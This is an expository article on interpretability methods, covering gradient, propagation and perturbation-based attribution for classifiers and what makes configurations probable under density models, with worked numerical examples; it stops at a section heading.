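# Which input features drive a neural network's decisions, and which make a configuration probable

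## The two questions and the terms they need

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable constants, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the function fits a body of data. A supervised model learns from inputs that come with answers, such as photographs labeled with the animal they show, and predicts the answer for a new input. An unsupervised model learns from inputs alone. The unsupervised models discussed here learn a probability distribution, so they can estimate how common or rare a photograph, a sentence or a protein sequence is.

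People who use a supervised model often want to know which parts of an input drove its decision. For a model of a probability distribution, the corresponding question is which features make an input probable. Research on both questions is called "explainable AI" or "interpretability". Montavon (2020) observed in *XAI Beyond Classifiers* that the field had so far mainly dealt with supervised models, although users of clustering and anomaly detection (the search for inputs unlike the rest) also need to know which input features support a result.

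### What "black box" means

Anyone who has a network's weights can write out its formula. A typical layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function, and the next layer does the same with the result. But the formula does not explain the network's decisions in a way a person could follow. AlexNet, an early image classifier, has 62 million parameters (Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues, 2020, *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*), and reading them would not show anyone why it classified a particular photograph as "horse".

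*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) distinguishes two kinds of black box, a function too complicated for any human to comprehend and a function that is proprietary. When complexity is the only obstacle, the researcher has the weights and can compute any derivative and read any hidden unit, but the network is still opaque to her. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) notes that computing hardware does not literally prevent "looking inside", and argues that knowing what a network represents may explain more than knowing its individual connection weights. When the owner keeps the weights secret, an outsider can only send inputs and record outputs, sometimes a full list of class probabilities and sometimes just the winning label. Methods that use exact derivatives need the weights. Methods that alter the input and compare the outputs work without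 them, but need many queries. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) describes opacity as a spectrum that varies with the observer's background knowledge.

### What a classifier computes

Write the input as x = (x_1, …, x_d). Each coordinate is an input feature: a pixel, a token (a word or piece of a word), a column of a table, a residue of a protein. One complete assignment of values to all of them is a configuration. A classifier with K classes turns x into K raw numbers f_1(x), …, f_K(x), the logits, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

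P(class i | x) = exp(f_i(x)) / [exp(f_1(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x))]

Suppose a network with three classes gives a photograph the logits 4 for horse, 2 for cow and 1 for dog. Softmax exponentiates these to get 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, then divides each by their sum to get the probabilities 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Adding 10 to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities, because the factor exp(10) cancels. Softmax depends only on differences between logits. The log of the ratio of the horse probability to the cow probability is 4 − 2 = 2, whatever the logit for dog. A single logit has no such fixed meaning, because the usual training objective depends only on the probabilities, which stay the same when all the logits shift by the same amount.

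### What a model of a distribution computes

A model of a distribution takes the same x and needs no classes. For discrete inputs such as text it gives a probability p(x). For continuous inputs it gives a density, which is probability per unit of volume. Either can be written through an energy E(x), a single number that is low for probable configurations:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

The energy E(x) of a configuration x is its negative log-probability, up to an additive constant. Dividing exp(−E(x)) by the normalizing constant Z, also called the partition function, makes the probabilities add up to one. Z is the sum of exp(−E(x)) over all configurations, or the integral in the continuous case.

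A black-and-white image of two pixels has four possible configurations. If the energy is 0 when the pixels match and 2 when they differ, then Z = 1 + 1 + 0.135 + 0.135 = 2.27, so each matching image has probability 0.44 and each of the others has 0.06. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 levels per colour has 12,288 input features, and the number of configurations, 256 to the power 12,288, has 29,593 digits. No computer can calculate Z for such images by adding up every term. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) explains that lowering the energy of one region takes probability away from everywhere else, so a region can't be treated in isolation either. *Shaping Useful Noise* (2026) still lists calibrated image likelihoods as hard to estimate.

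We can compare the probabilities of two configurations using only their energy difference, without computing Z. In the two-pixel example, we can calculate from the energies alone that a matching image is exp(2) ≈ 7.4 times as probable as a non-matching one. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains that adding a constant to every energy multiplies Z and every unnormalized probability by the same factor, so the density doesn't change.

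The log-density gradient, ∇ log p(x) = −∇E(x), does not contain Z either, since Z does not depend on x. The literature on diffusion models calls this gradient the "score". Each entry is the rate at which the log-density changes as one input feature increases. For a Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ, *Statistical Inference via Generative Models* (2026) gives the gradient as −Σ⁻¹(x − μ), which points towards the mean. Suppose two independent pixels both have mean 0.5, with standard deviations 0.2 and 0.05, and take the values 0.9 and 0.6. Each is two standard deviations from its mean and adds 2 to the energy compared with its value there, but their gradient entries are −10 and −40. The pixels therefore contribute equally when the image is compared with the mean, while the same small change affects the log-density four times as much in the second pixel as in the first.

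Gradients add up to differences. Lai and colleagues recover the log-density at x from its value at a reference point x_0 by integrating along the straight line between them:

log p(x) = log p(x_0) + ∫₀¹ ∇ log p(x_0 + t(x − x_0)) · (x − x_0) dt

In theory, then, the gradient carries as much information as the density, but in practice it may not. *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025) gives the example of an equal mixture of two Gaussians in 1,000 dimensions, whose samples lie near two spheres with almost nothing in between. A network with accurate gradients near the samples still got the energies wrong, because any path from one sphere to the other crosses a region without data. To fix this, the paper trains one energy network on images at many noise levels and also fits the energy's derivative with respect to the noise level.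 At the highest noise level, the distribution is close to a Gaussian of known entropy, which fixes the normalizing constant.

The main families of unsupervised model differ in how they deal with Z:

- A kernel density estimator puts a small bump of probability around each training example and averages the bumps.
- An autoregressive model, such as a typical language model, predicts each feature from the ones before it and multiplies the conditional probabilities, each of which is normalized by construction.
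- A normalizing flow maps x through an invertible function to a simple distribution such as a Gaussian, and corrects for how far the map stretches or squeezes volume.
- A variational autoencoder generates x from hidden variables and yields a lower bound on log p(x), because the exact value needs an integral over all their values.
- An energy-based model uses a network for E(x) and leaves Z unknown.
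- A diffusion model learns to remove noise step by step, which amounts to learning log-density gradients at many noise levels; log p(x) then comes from a bound or from a costly integration.

The energy notation fits all six. *Neural Density Estimation and Likelihood-free Inference* (2019) describes a model with an exact density as an energy-based model whose normalizing constant is always 1. Generative adversarial networks turn random noise into images without defining a density, so they have no p(x) to explain. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) reports that kernel density estimators can be rewritten as neural networks without retraining, so tools designed for networks can be applied to them. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), the rewritten estimator first computes distances to the training examples and then takes a soft minimum over them. The explanation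 method works backwards through both steps to the input features.

### Kinds of feature and kinds of explanation

"Feature" has two meanings in this literature. Input features are parts of the input, such as the pixels that show a horse's mane. A learned feature is a pattern represented inside the model. It can be a hidden unit whose activation rises whenever a mane is in the picture, or a direction in the space of activations. An attribution gives each input feature a number that measures how much it mattered for one output. Zhang and colleagues treat attribution and the interpretation of hidden units as separate types of explanation.

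They also order explanations from local to global. A local explanation covers one input, such as the mane driving the decision on this photograph. A global explanation describes the whole model, for example that manes raise the horse logit wherever they appear. Explanations of a group of similar inputs lie in between. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) similarly distinguishes describing how a black box works from explaining a single outcome, and notes that one can attempt the second without understanding the system in general. A local finding does not generalize by itself, because the same pixels may matter differently in another picture.

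The two questions here concern input features, though one could also explain the horse decision by pointing to the training photographs that led the network to it. In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang (2025) distinguishes attribution to input features, to training data and to internal components, but argues that all three rely on similar techniques, such as perturbations and gradients.

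### Rather than what?

"Why is this a horse?" is short for a longer question. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of philosophy and psychology for AI researchers, reports that people explain an event relative to another event that did not occur. They answer the question "Why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q is the foil, though often nobody states the foil. In one of the review's examples, a program that sorts arthropods is asked why it labelled an image a beetle rather than a spider. It answers that the animal has six legs. That answer doesn't need to mention eyes, wings or stingers, though a complete account of the label would.

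Some philosophers reject the general thesis that explanations are contrastive. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom the review discusses, hold that people also ask plain-fact questions, typically out of curiosity, and that these have no hidden foil and call for an uninterrupted causal chain. Ruben, according to *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), doubts that causal explanations must be contrastive and thinks traditional theories could accommodate them if they were. The dispute matters less for neural networks because their arithmetic already involves comparison. Softmax depends on differences between logits, only relative energies matter, and measuring a feature's contribution requires another value the feature could have had.

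A classifier allows two kinds of comparison. One can hold the input fixed and compare classes, or hold the class fixed and compare the input with a baseline, a reference input such as a black image or the data average. A density model has a single output, so the comparison has to be with another configuration. In full, the questions are these:

1. Given a classifier f, an input x and a class i, how much does each input feature of x contribute to f_i(x) − f_j(x) for another class j, or to f_i(x) − f_i(x′) for a baseline x′?
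2. Given a model with density p and a configuration x, how much does each input feature, alone or jointly with others, contribute to log p(x) − log p(x′) = E(x′) − E(x) for a comparison configuration x′?

Both questions are about the trained model, so an answer to either may be wrong about real horses. A high log p(x) does not mean that x is typical of what the model generates.

### One photograph, two models

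Suppose the photograph with logits 4 for horse, 2 for cow and 1 for dog shows a horse in long grass, and that replacing the grass with a plain surface changes the logits to 2.5 for horse, 0.5 for cow and 1 for dog. The gap between horse and dog shrinks from 3 to 1.5, so the grass accounted for half of the gap behind "horse rather than dog". The gap between horse and cow is 2 in both versions, so the grass contributed nothing to "horse rather than cow". These numbers are hypothetical, but a network trained on pictures of horses and cows in fields could well behave like this.

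A density model can also score both versions. Guth and colleagues trained one on ImageNet64, a large collection of photographs at 64 by 64 pixels. The log-probabilities covered a broad range, with sparse images at the top and densely textured ones at the bottom. Overall brightness made little difference, while a wider range between dark and light lowered the probability. Such a model would probably give the version with the plain surface a higher log-density, so the grass that favored "horse" over "dog" would make the photograph less probable.

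It is less clear how far to trust that pattern. Two of their networks, trained on separate portions of the data, gave nearly identical log-probabilities, so the ranking is unlikely to be an accident of the training sample. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) found the same order, with single objects on plain backgrounds at the top. But the model in *Learning Energy-Based Models from Stochastic Interpolants using Spatiotemporal Differences* (2026) gave the highest densities to images with sharp contours and the lowest to blurrier images with regular geometric patterns. Its reported likelihood on test images is better than that of Guth and colleagues, so one cannot dismiss it as the poorer fit, although they warn that pre-processing and the type of estimator can each shift such figures by half a bit per dimension or more. Two models can fit the data about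 equally well on average and still rank images differently.

There is a way to slide from one question to the other. Falkiewicz, Lavda and colleagues (2026), in *Learning ω-Powered Conditional Distributions with Importance-Weighted Flow Matching*, study distributions whose log-density, up to a constant, is

log p(x) + ω [log p(x | y) − log p(x)]

for a class y and a number ω. At ω = 0 this is the plain density. By Bayes' rule the bracket equals log P(y | x) − log P(y), which is a classifier's log-probability for the class minus a constant, and its share grows with ω. They ranked real ImageNet images by this quantity and used CLIP, a network that scores how well a picture fits a text, to see what changed in the ranking. On average the ranking shifted as ω rose, but classes responded differently and some reversed direction along the way. They call the analysis exploratory, with reason: an error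 of ε in the bracket multiplies the weight of an image by exp((ω − 1)ε), so at ω = 4 an error of 1 inflates it twentyfold.

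## Attribution from gradients and backward passes

Backpropagation computes the derivative of an output with respect to every input feature in a single backward pass, applying the chain rule layer by layer from the output back to the input. Training uses backpropagation to adjust the weights. Many attribution methods use the same pass, or a modified version, to estimate which input features mattered.

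### Sensitivity and contribution

The derivative measures sensitivity: how much the output changes when a feature changes slightly. A contribution is the part of the output, counted from a baseline, that a feature accounts for. The two already differ for a linear model:

f(x) = w_1 x_1 + … + w_d x_d + c

In a linear model with weights w_i, the sensitivity to feature i is w_i, while the feature's contribution relative to a baseline b is w_i(x_i − b_i). For example, if f(x) = 3x_1 + 0.5x_2, the input is (0.1, 4) and the baseline is all zeros, the sensitivities are 3 and 0.5, but the contributions are 0.3 and 2. A small increase in x_1 therefore raises the output more than an equal increase in x_2, even though x_2 contributes most of the output of 2.3.

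The contributions in a linear model add up to f(x) − f(b). A nonlinear network has no fixed weight w_i to multiply by, because its derivative changes with the input, and attribution methods differ in what they use instead.

### Saliency, gradient times input and SmoothGrad

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, approximated an image classifier near a given photograph by a linear model. The coefficients of that model are the derivatives of the class logit S_c, and their absolute values form a saliency map:

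M_i = |∂S_c/∂x_i|

For colour images, "Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" builds its saliency maps from the largest value among the three colour channels at each pixel. To test whether the maps could locate objects, the paper starts a colour segmentation from the pixels in the top 5% of saliency and draws a box around the result. This method had an error rate of 46.4% in a 2013 competition, against 29.9% for the winner, although its network was trained only on class labels and the winner was also trained on boxes.

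Saliency tends to be high near the object, but a high value only means that changing the pixel would change the score. Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015), in *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition*, trained a small network to detect a handwritten digit from 0 to 3 beside a distracting digit from 4 to 9. Maps of squared derivatives put considerable weight on the border of the image, which holds no information. Adding a stroke at the border could have changed the score, even though no stroke was there to contribute to it.

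Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the feature:

A_i = x_i · ∂S_c/∂x_i

For a linear model, multiplying the gradient by the input, x_i · ∂f/∂x_i, gives exactly the contribution of feature i relative to a baseline of zeros. For a nonlinear network, this product assumes that the derivative at x stays constant from 0 to x_i.

Maps of raw derivatives also look noisy. Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Explainability*, describe SmoothGrad as a way to reduce the noise. It computes the map for n copies of the input, each with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and averages them:

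A_SG(x) = (1/n) Σ_k A(x + noise_k)

Averaging suppresses derivatives that fluctuate between nearly identical inputs. When A is a saliency map, the average still measures sensitivity, but over a neighbourhood of x.

### Saturation and integrated gradients

Consider a function of two features, where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0:

f(x_1, x_2) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x_1 − x_2)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as x_1 + x_2 rises from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At the input (1, 1) the output is 1 and small changes have no effect, so saliency and gradient times input are both zero. SmoothGrad with σ = 0.5 gives each feature about 0.08, because about 8% of the noisy copies land where the output is still rising. Yet the two features account for the whole difference between this output and the output of 0 at (0, 0).

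Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, used a one-variable version of this example to argue against plain gradients. Their alternative, integrated gradients, averages the derivative along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input and multiplies the average by the distance the feature moved:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

With the baseline (0, 0), the line runs through the points (α, α). Both derivatives are 1 while α is below 0.5 and 0 after that, so each integral is 0.5. Each feature gets 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and the two attributions sum to f(1, 1) − f(0, 0) = 1. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the attributions always sum to the difference between f at the input and f at the baseline, which is the completeness property. Lai and colleagues use the same line integral to recover log-densities, but integrated gradients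 keeps each feature's term separate instead of adding them.

A computer approximates the integral with an average over several points. In the example, 10 equally spaced points ending at the input give 0.4 per feature and a sum of 0.8, while 100 points give 0.49 and 0.98. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the correct total, though a translation network needed up to 1,000. They recommend checking the sum and adding points if it is too far from that total.

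*Gradient times input* equals integrated gradients with a zero baseline when a ReLU network has no added constants (biases). Doubling the input to such a network doubles the output, and the derivatives stay the same along the line from zero. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) states this equality for all functions that scale this way. The equality doesn't hold in the saturation example because of its added constants.

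Integrated gradients also helped find a mistake in a network that predicts molecular activity. Several atoms in a molecule received identical attributions even though they had different neighbours. Sundararajan and colleagues traced this to the architecture, which did not fully mix the features of atoms with those of atom pairs. In a network that sorts questions by type of answer, they found that the word "charles" counted as evidence for a yes/no question. The chemistry case is more convincing because the architecture is independent evidence of the fault.

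### The axioms

Why trust one formula over another? Deleting the highest-rated pixels and watching the score fall seems like a natural test, but the score may fall just because the altered image looks strange to the network. Sundararajan and colleagues concluded that no experiment they could think of separated errors of the explanation from errors of the model or effects of the altered data. They turned to axioms, properties that any good attribution should have:

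- Completeness: the attributions sum to f(x) − f(x′).
- Zero for unused features: a feature on which f does not depend gets zero.
- Linearity: the attributions for a·f_1 + b·f_2 are a times those for f_1 plus b times those for f_2.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions.
- Symmetry: features that f treats identically, with equal values in the input and in the baseline, get equal attributions.

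Completeness is a weak requirement by itself. Montavon and colleagues point out that dividing the output equally among all pixels, or assigning all of it to the first pixel, would satisfy it. The rule about unused features excludes both schemes. Saliency fails completeness, and its absolute value also breaks linearity.

Path methods generalize integrated gradients by allowing the path from the baseline to the input to curve. Friedman's theorem on cost sharing in economics implies that only path methods and averages of them satisfy the first four axioms. Among methods that use a single path, only the one with a straight path also satisfies symmetry. Averages over several paths can satisfy it too. For example, Shapley values average over paths that add features one at a time, in every possible order.

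The remaining choice can change the attributions a lot. Let f = min(x_1, x_2), with the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to x_1, because x_1 is the smaller value along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values assign 0.5 to each feature, because neither can raise the minimum alone. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one of these answers "somewhat subjective". The axioms exclude many methods but don't determine how to divide credit among features that work together.

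### The choice of baseline

None of the axioms specifies the baseline. Suppose an image has two pixels, one on a black camera with value 0 and one on a white wall with value 1. A network computes its camera score from the contrast, f = x_wall − x_camera, so the score is 1. The function is linear, and integrated gradients gives these attributions:

| Baseline | Score at the baseline | Camera pixel | Wall pixel |
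|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| White (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Grey (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All three rows satisfy completeness. With a black baseline, the camera pixel gets zero attribution because x_i − x′_i = 0, regardless of the derivative. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes the same objection, also using a black camera. The problem is serious in medicine. *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects a black baseline for skin-cancer images because melanomas are dark and would receive almost no attribution.

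Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and conveys no signal. They add the second condition because a tiny, deliberate change to a photograph of a microscope can bring its elephant score to zero while the picture still shows the microscope. The two conditions don't determine which baseline to use in the two-pixel example, since a uniform image of any shade has no contrast and scores zero. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) notes that black images are also usually outliers for a trained network, and suggests that there may be no baseline that both suits all inputs and stays close to the data.

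One response is to average attributions over many baselines drawn from the dataset, as expected gradients does, the method in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019). No single pixel value then gets zero automatically. If half of the baselines were black and half were white, the two pixels would get 0.5 each. The attributions sum to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over the dataset. The comparison is therefore with typical data, and a feature that nearly always has the same value will still get little attribution.

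Other papers respond by trying to define absence more carefully. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (2022) argues that "missingness" has no quantitative measure, so nobody can tell how much information remains after pixels are replaced. *Best of both worlds* (2021) lists black, white, noisy, average and median images as baselines, along with one that makes the network as uncertain as possible between its classes. This last option defines the baseline by the network's output, but an uncertain network may still be responding to features in the image.

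A generative model can instead produce a realistic picture without the object. *Global Counterfactual Directions* (2024) describes MedXGAN, which trains an image generator together with the classifier. It interpolates between the hidden variables of the original picture and the one without the object, and averages the classifier's gradients over the images generated along the way. These images should look more natural than a photograph fading to black. But their path is curved in pixel space, while the formula still multiplies the average gradient by the straight-line difference x_i − x′_i, so the attributions need not sum to the change in output. They also depend on what the generator has learned about plausible images.

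A more basic reply is to accept that attributions depend on the baseline, because each baseline corresponds to a different question. Explaining why an image gets this score rather than a black image's score is different from explaining why it gets this score rather than a white image's, and the table gives the correct answer in each case. The dependence causes errors when someone reads a heatmap without knowing the baseline and takes a dark region to be unimportant.

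### Grad-CAM

Pixels are not the only place to measure gradients. In a convolutional network, the last convolutional layer produces a set of grids, called feature maps. Each records how strongly one learned feature is present at each position. Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, averages the derivative of the class logit over each feature map A^k and uses the average as the weight of that map:

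α_k = average over positions (u, v) of ∂S_c/∂A^k_uv

L_uv = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k_uv)

For example, one map might have the value 4 in the top left corner and another the value 3 in the bottom right, with zeros elsewhere in both. If their weights are 0.5 and −1, the weighted sum is 2 in the top left and −3 in the bottom right. The ReLU sets the negative value to zero, so only the top left stays positive. The resulting map has the low resolution of the final layer, so software enlarges it to cover the photograph. It shows roughly where the evidence for a class is, and its values do not sum to the logit.

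### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output itself. It starts with the logit, which it treats as a quantity of relevance, and passes it backwards. Each neuron distributes its relevance among its inputs, and the conservation rule requires the total to stay the same at every layer:

Σ_i R_i (lower layer) = Σ_j R_j (upper layer) = f(x)

The basic ε-rule distributes relevance in proportion to what each input added to the neuron in the forward pass:

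R_i = Σ_j [x_i w_ij / (Σ_i′ x_i′ w_i′j + ε)] R_j

The small number ε prevents division by zero. Constants added inside the network, called biases, also absorb some relevance, so in practice relevance is only approximately conserved.

Here is a network small enough to do by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden neurons and no biases:

h_1 = ReLU(3x_1 − x_2), h_2 = ReLU(x_1 + 2x_2), f = h_1 + h_2

At the input (2, 1), the hidden neurons are h_1 = 5 and h_2 = 4. The output is their sum, 9, so h_1 receives relevance 5 and h_2 receives 4. The inputs x_1 and x_2 contributed 6 and −1 to h_1, so the rule passes back 6 × 5/5 = 6 to x_1 and −1 × 5/5 = −1 to x_2. Each input contributed 2 to h_2, so the rule passes 2 back to each. In total, x_1 receives 6 + 2 = 8 and x_2 receives −1 + 2 = 1, which still add up to 9. Gradient times input gives the same answer here, since the derivatives are 4 and 1, and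 4 × 2 = 8 and 1 × 1 = 1.

Other rules also conserve relevance. The z⁺-rule counts only positive contributions, so all 5 units from h_1 go to x_1. The w²-rule divides relevance in proportion to the squared weights, which are in the ratio 9 to 1 for h_1 and 1 to 4 for h_2.

Deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon and colleagues developed, gives these rules a common basis. An ordinary Taylor decomposition looks for a root point, a nearby input x̃ at which the output is zero, and assigns each feature the derivative at x̃ times (x_i − x̃_i). For a whole network root points are expensive to find, and the approximation drops terms that involve several features at once. The deep version does the calculation separately for each neuron. An active ReLU neuron is linear, so nothing is lost. Each rule corresponds to a different choice of root point:

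| Rule | Root point for h_1 | x_1 | x_2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-rule, with ε near 0 | (0, 0) | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| z⁺-rule | (1/3, 1) | 7 | 2 | 9 |
| w²-rule | (0.5, 1.5) | 5.3 | 3.7 | 9 |

3x_1 − x_2 is zero at all three root points, so each acts as a baseline for that neuron. LRP users don't have to supply a baseline because their choice of rule sets one for every neuron. They can choose the rule based on the kind of data. The w²-rule uses the nearest root point and suits unrestricted inputs, while the z⁺-rule never needs negative values and suits layers after a ReLU.

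In the experiment with pairs of digits, ordinary Taylor decomposition lost a large fraction of the relevance, while deep Taylor decomposition conserved it. The network had one hidden layer, and Montavon and colleagues forced its biases to be zero or negative so that a root point would exist. In a deeper network, a neuron's relevance is no longer simply its activation, so the derivation also needs a model of how relevance depends on the layer below.

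LRP does not satisfy implementation invariance, so two networks that give identical outputs for every input can get different explanations. The chain rule makes ordinary derivatives independent of how a network breaks up a calculation, but Sundararajan and colleagues show that the chain rule does not hold for the finite differences that LRP uses.

### Adapting propagation to transformers

Most language models and many recent image classifiers are transformers. In an attention layer, each token receives a weighted average of "value" vectors computed from other tokens. The weights are proportions that a softmax computes from products of "query" and "key" vectors. The layer therefore multiplies weights by values, both of which depend on the input, and the rules for linear layers do not cover this.

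*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reviews evidence that quite different attention weights can produce nearly identical predictions, which is a reason not to read the weights themselves as an explanation. Attention rollout multiplies the matrices (A + I)/2 of successive layers, where A is a layer's attention matrix and the identity matrix I represents the copy of each token that bypasses attention. But it ignores the value vectors and everything else the layers compute.

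*Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted LRP to transformers to rank attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, but did not trace relevance back to the input. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) found that conservation can fail badly in these networks and proposed treating parts of the forward calculation as constants during the backward pass. This version, CP-LRP, holds the attention weights constant, so relevance flows only through the value vectors. It also holds the scale in normalization layers constant. Otherwise, gradient times input, summed over a token's vector, would be zero, because these layers bring each vector to a standard size and doubling it does not change the result.

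AttnLRP, a method from 2024, also sends relevance through the attention weights. At each product, it splits the relevance equally between the two factors, then passes the attention weights' share back through the softmax to the queries and keys. This can credit a token for directing attention even if its value vector contributed little. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that equal splitting can give different attributions for the same function, depending on how the multiplications are grouped. For example, f = x_1x_2x_3 equals 24 at (2, 3, 4). A network that computes (x_1x_2)x_3 gives the features 6, 6 and 12, while one that computes x_1(x_2x_3) gives them 12, 6 and 6.

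Which version works better depends on the test. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, asked language models to choose between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and explained the difference between the two logits. A good explanation should highlight the subject of the verb. The table gives the share of correctly answered sentences in which the subject was among the two highest-rated tokens:

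| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with constant attention weights | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Gradient size | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Random | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

ALTI-Logit also divides the logit among tokens, but it does not trace relevance back through the feed-forward layers. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking changes between models with such similar components. The test also assumes that a model that picks the right verb form does so because of the subject, which is likely but not certain.

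You et al. compared attributions with leave-one-out scores, the change in the logit when one token is masked. On sentences from film reviews, the correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for integrated gradients. On longer reviews, the two LRP versions scored almost the same, at 0.26 and 0.25. You et al. trace much of AttnLRP's error to its linear approximation of the softmax. However, leave-one-out is a debatable standard, because no method that satisfies completeness can always match it. In the three-factor example, it assigns 24 to each feature, a total of 72 for an output of 24.

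*Revisiting LRP* (2025) proves that ignoring the relevance of positional embeddings, the vectors that encode word order, breaks conservation, and it adds propagation rules for them. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) runs LRP on the graph of elementary operations that software records for computing derivatives, so it does not depend on a particular architecture. *LIG* (2026) applies integrated gradients within each layer instead of using propagation rules, and completeness takes the place of conservation. Relevance can also help locate important components inside a model. The standard test, activation patching, replaces an internal activation with one from a different input and records the effect. *RelP* (2025) found that LRP approximates these effects better than ordinary gradients do.

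Newer image transformers cause further problems because they merge neighbouring patches or restrict attention to small windows. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) breaks these networks down into four kinds of operation: linear maps, products of two activations, normalizations or gates, and rearrangements. It defines one rule for each, so a new combination of the same operations needs no new derivation. In the paper's comparison, AttnLRP's treatment of the softmax retained 0.29 of the relevance, while holding the attention weights constant retained 0.82. On EfficientViT, whose attention layers leave no final feature map for Grad-CAM to use, Grad-CAM's highest-rated pixel fell on the object less often than a random point would, while HiLRP's fell on it 97% of the time.

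That last figure is less impressive than it looks. Nishankar and colleagues report that a fixed blob in the middle of the frame also gets a near-perfect score when the objects are large and centred. They also found maps that located the object well even though their total relevance had collapsed to zero. A heatmap can therefore locate the right object without measuring how the logit divides among the pixels.

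## Attribution by removing features, and Shapley values

Removing features and observing how the output changes can show which ones matter, even without access to the network's weights. Removing them one at a time can mislead, because features can substitute for each other or work only in combination. Most networks also have no input value that means "absent", so some other value has to replace the one removed.

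### Occlusion and learned masks

Occlusion covers one part R of the input at a time and records the drop in the output:

A_R = f(x) − f(x with R covered)

R might be the area under a grey square that slides across an image, or a word in a text. For example, a hypothetical model might rate a beer's aroma from a review containing the words "great", "smell", "fragrant" and "glass". It outputs 0.9 if "great" and "smell" are both present. Otherwise it outputs 0.8 if "fragrant" is present and 0 if not. The full review scores 0.9, and blanking out either "great" or "smell" lowers the score to 0.8, so each of those words gets an attribution of 0.1. Blanking out "fragrant" changes nothing, even though that word alone would be enough for 0.8. Occlusion therefore gives "fragrant" the same zero attribution as "glass", which the model ignores.

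One remedy is to search for a whole region at once. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, assign each pixel u a number m_u between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the pixel alone and 0 replaces it with a constant colour, random noise or a blur. They then look for the mask m that minimizes

λ Σ_u (1 − m_u) + f_c(x altered by m)

The first term penalizes every deleted pixel, and the second is the network's score for class c. The result is a small region whose removal stops the network from recognizing the object. Fong and Vedaldi also describe the reverse search, for the smallest region that keeps the score high when the rest of the image is deleted. Both definitions use only the network's outputs, but Fong and Vedaldi find the masks by gradient descent, which also requires the network's derivatives.

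An optimizer that can choose any mask tends to find masks that fool the network. One mask added swirls along the rim of a cup, and another left a pole intact but added sharp artifacts to the sky. Fong and Vedaldi reduced the problem by randomly shifting the mask by a few pixels during the search, penalizing abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and enlarging the mask from a 28 by 28 grid.

Anyone can check such a mask by editing the picture. In a photograph of a truck, an earlier method highlighted the back bumper, but blurring a box there raised the predicted probability of a truck from 0.717 to 0.850. For the class "chocolate sauce", the learned mask covered a spoon, and blurring the spoon lowered the score more than blurring the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi looked at some of the training pictures for that class and found more spoons than jars.

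### Local linear surrogates

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, makes many altered copies of an input, each with some features removed, and fits a linear model to the network's outputs. Let z_i be 1 if a copy keeps feature i and 0 if not. LIME chooses the coefficients a_0, …, a_d that minimize

Σ_z π(z) [f(z) − a_0 − a_1 z_1 − … − a_d z_d]²

where f(z) is the output for the copy and the weight π(z) is larger for copies that are closer to the original. The coefficients a_1, …, a_d are the attributions. For images, the features are usually patches of similar neighbouring pixels, so the heatmap is coarse, and Fong and Vedaldi report that it takes about 5,000 altered copies.

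If all 16 possible copies of the beer review count equally, the fit gives 0.25 each to "great" and "smell", 0.6 to "fragrant" and 0 to "glass". "Fragrant" now gets credit because some copies lack "great" and "smell". But the fitted model predicts 1.08 for the full review instead of 0.9, because a sum of separate word effects cannot represent "either this pair or that word".

### Necessary features and sufficient sets

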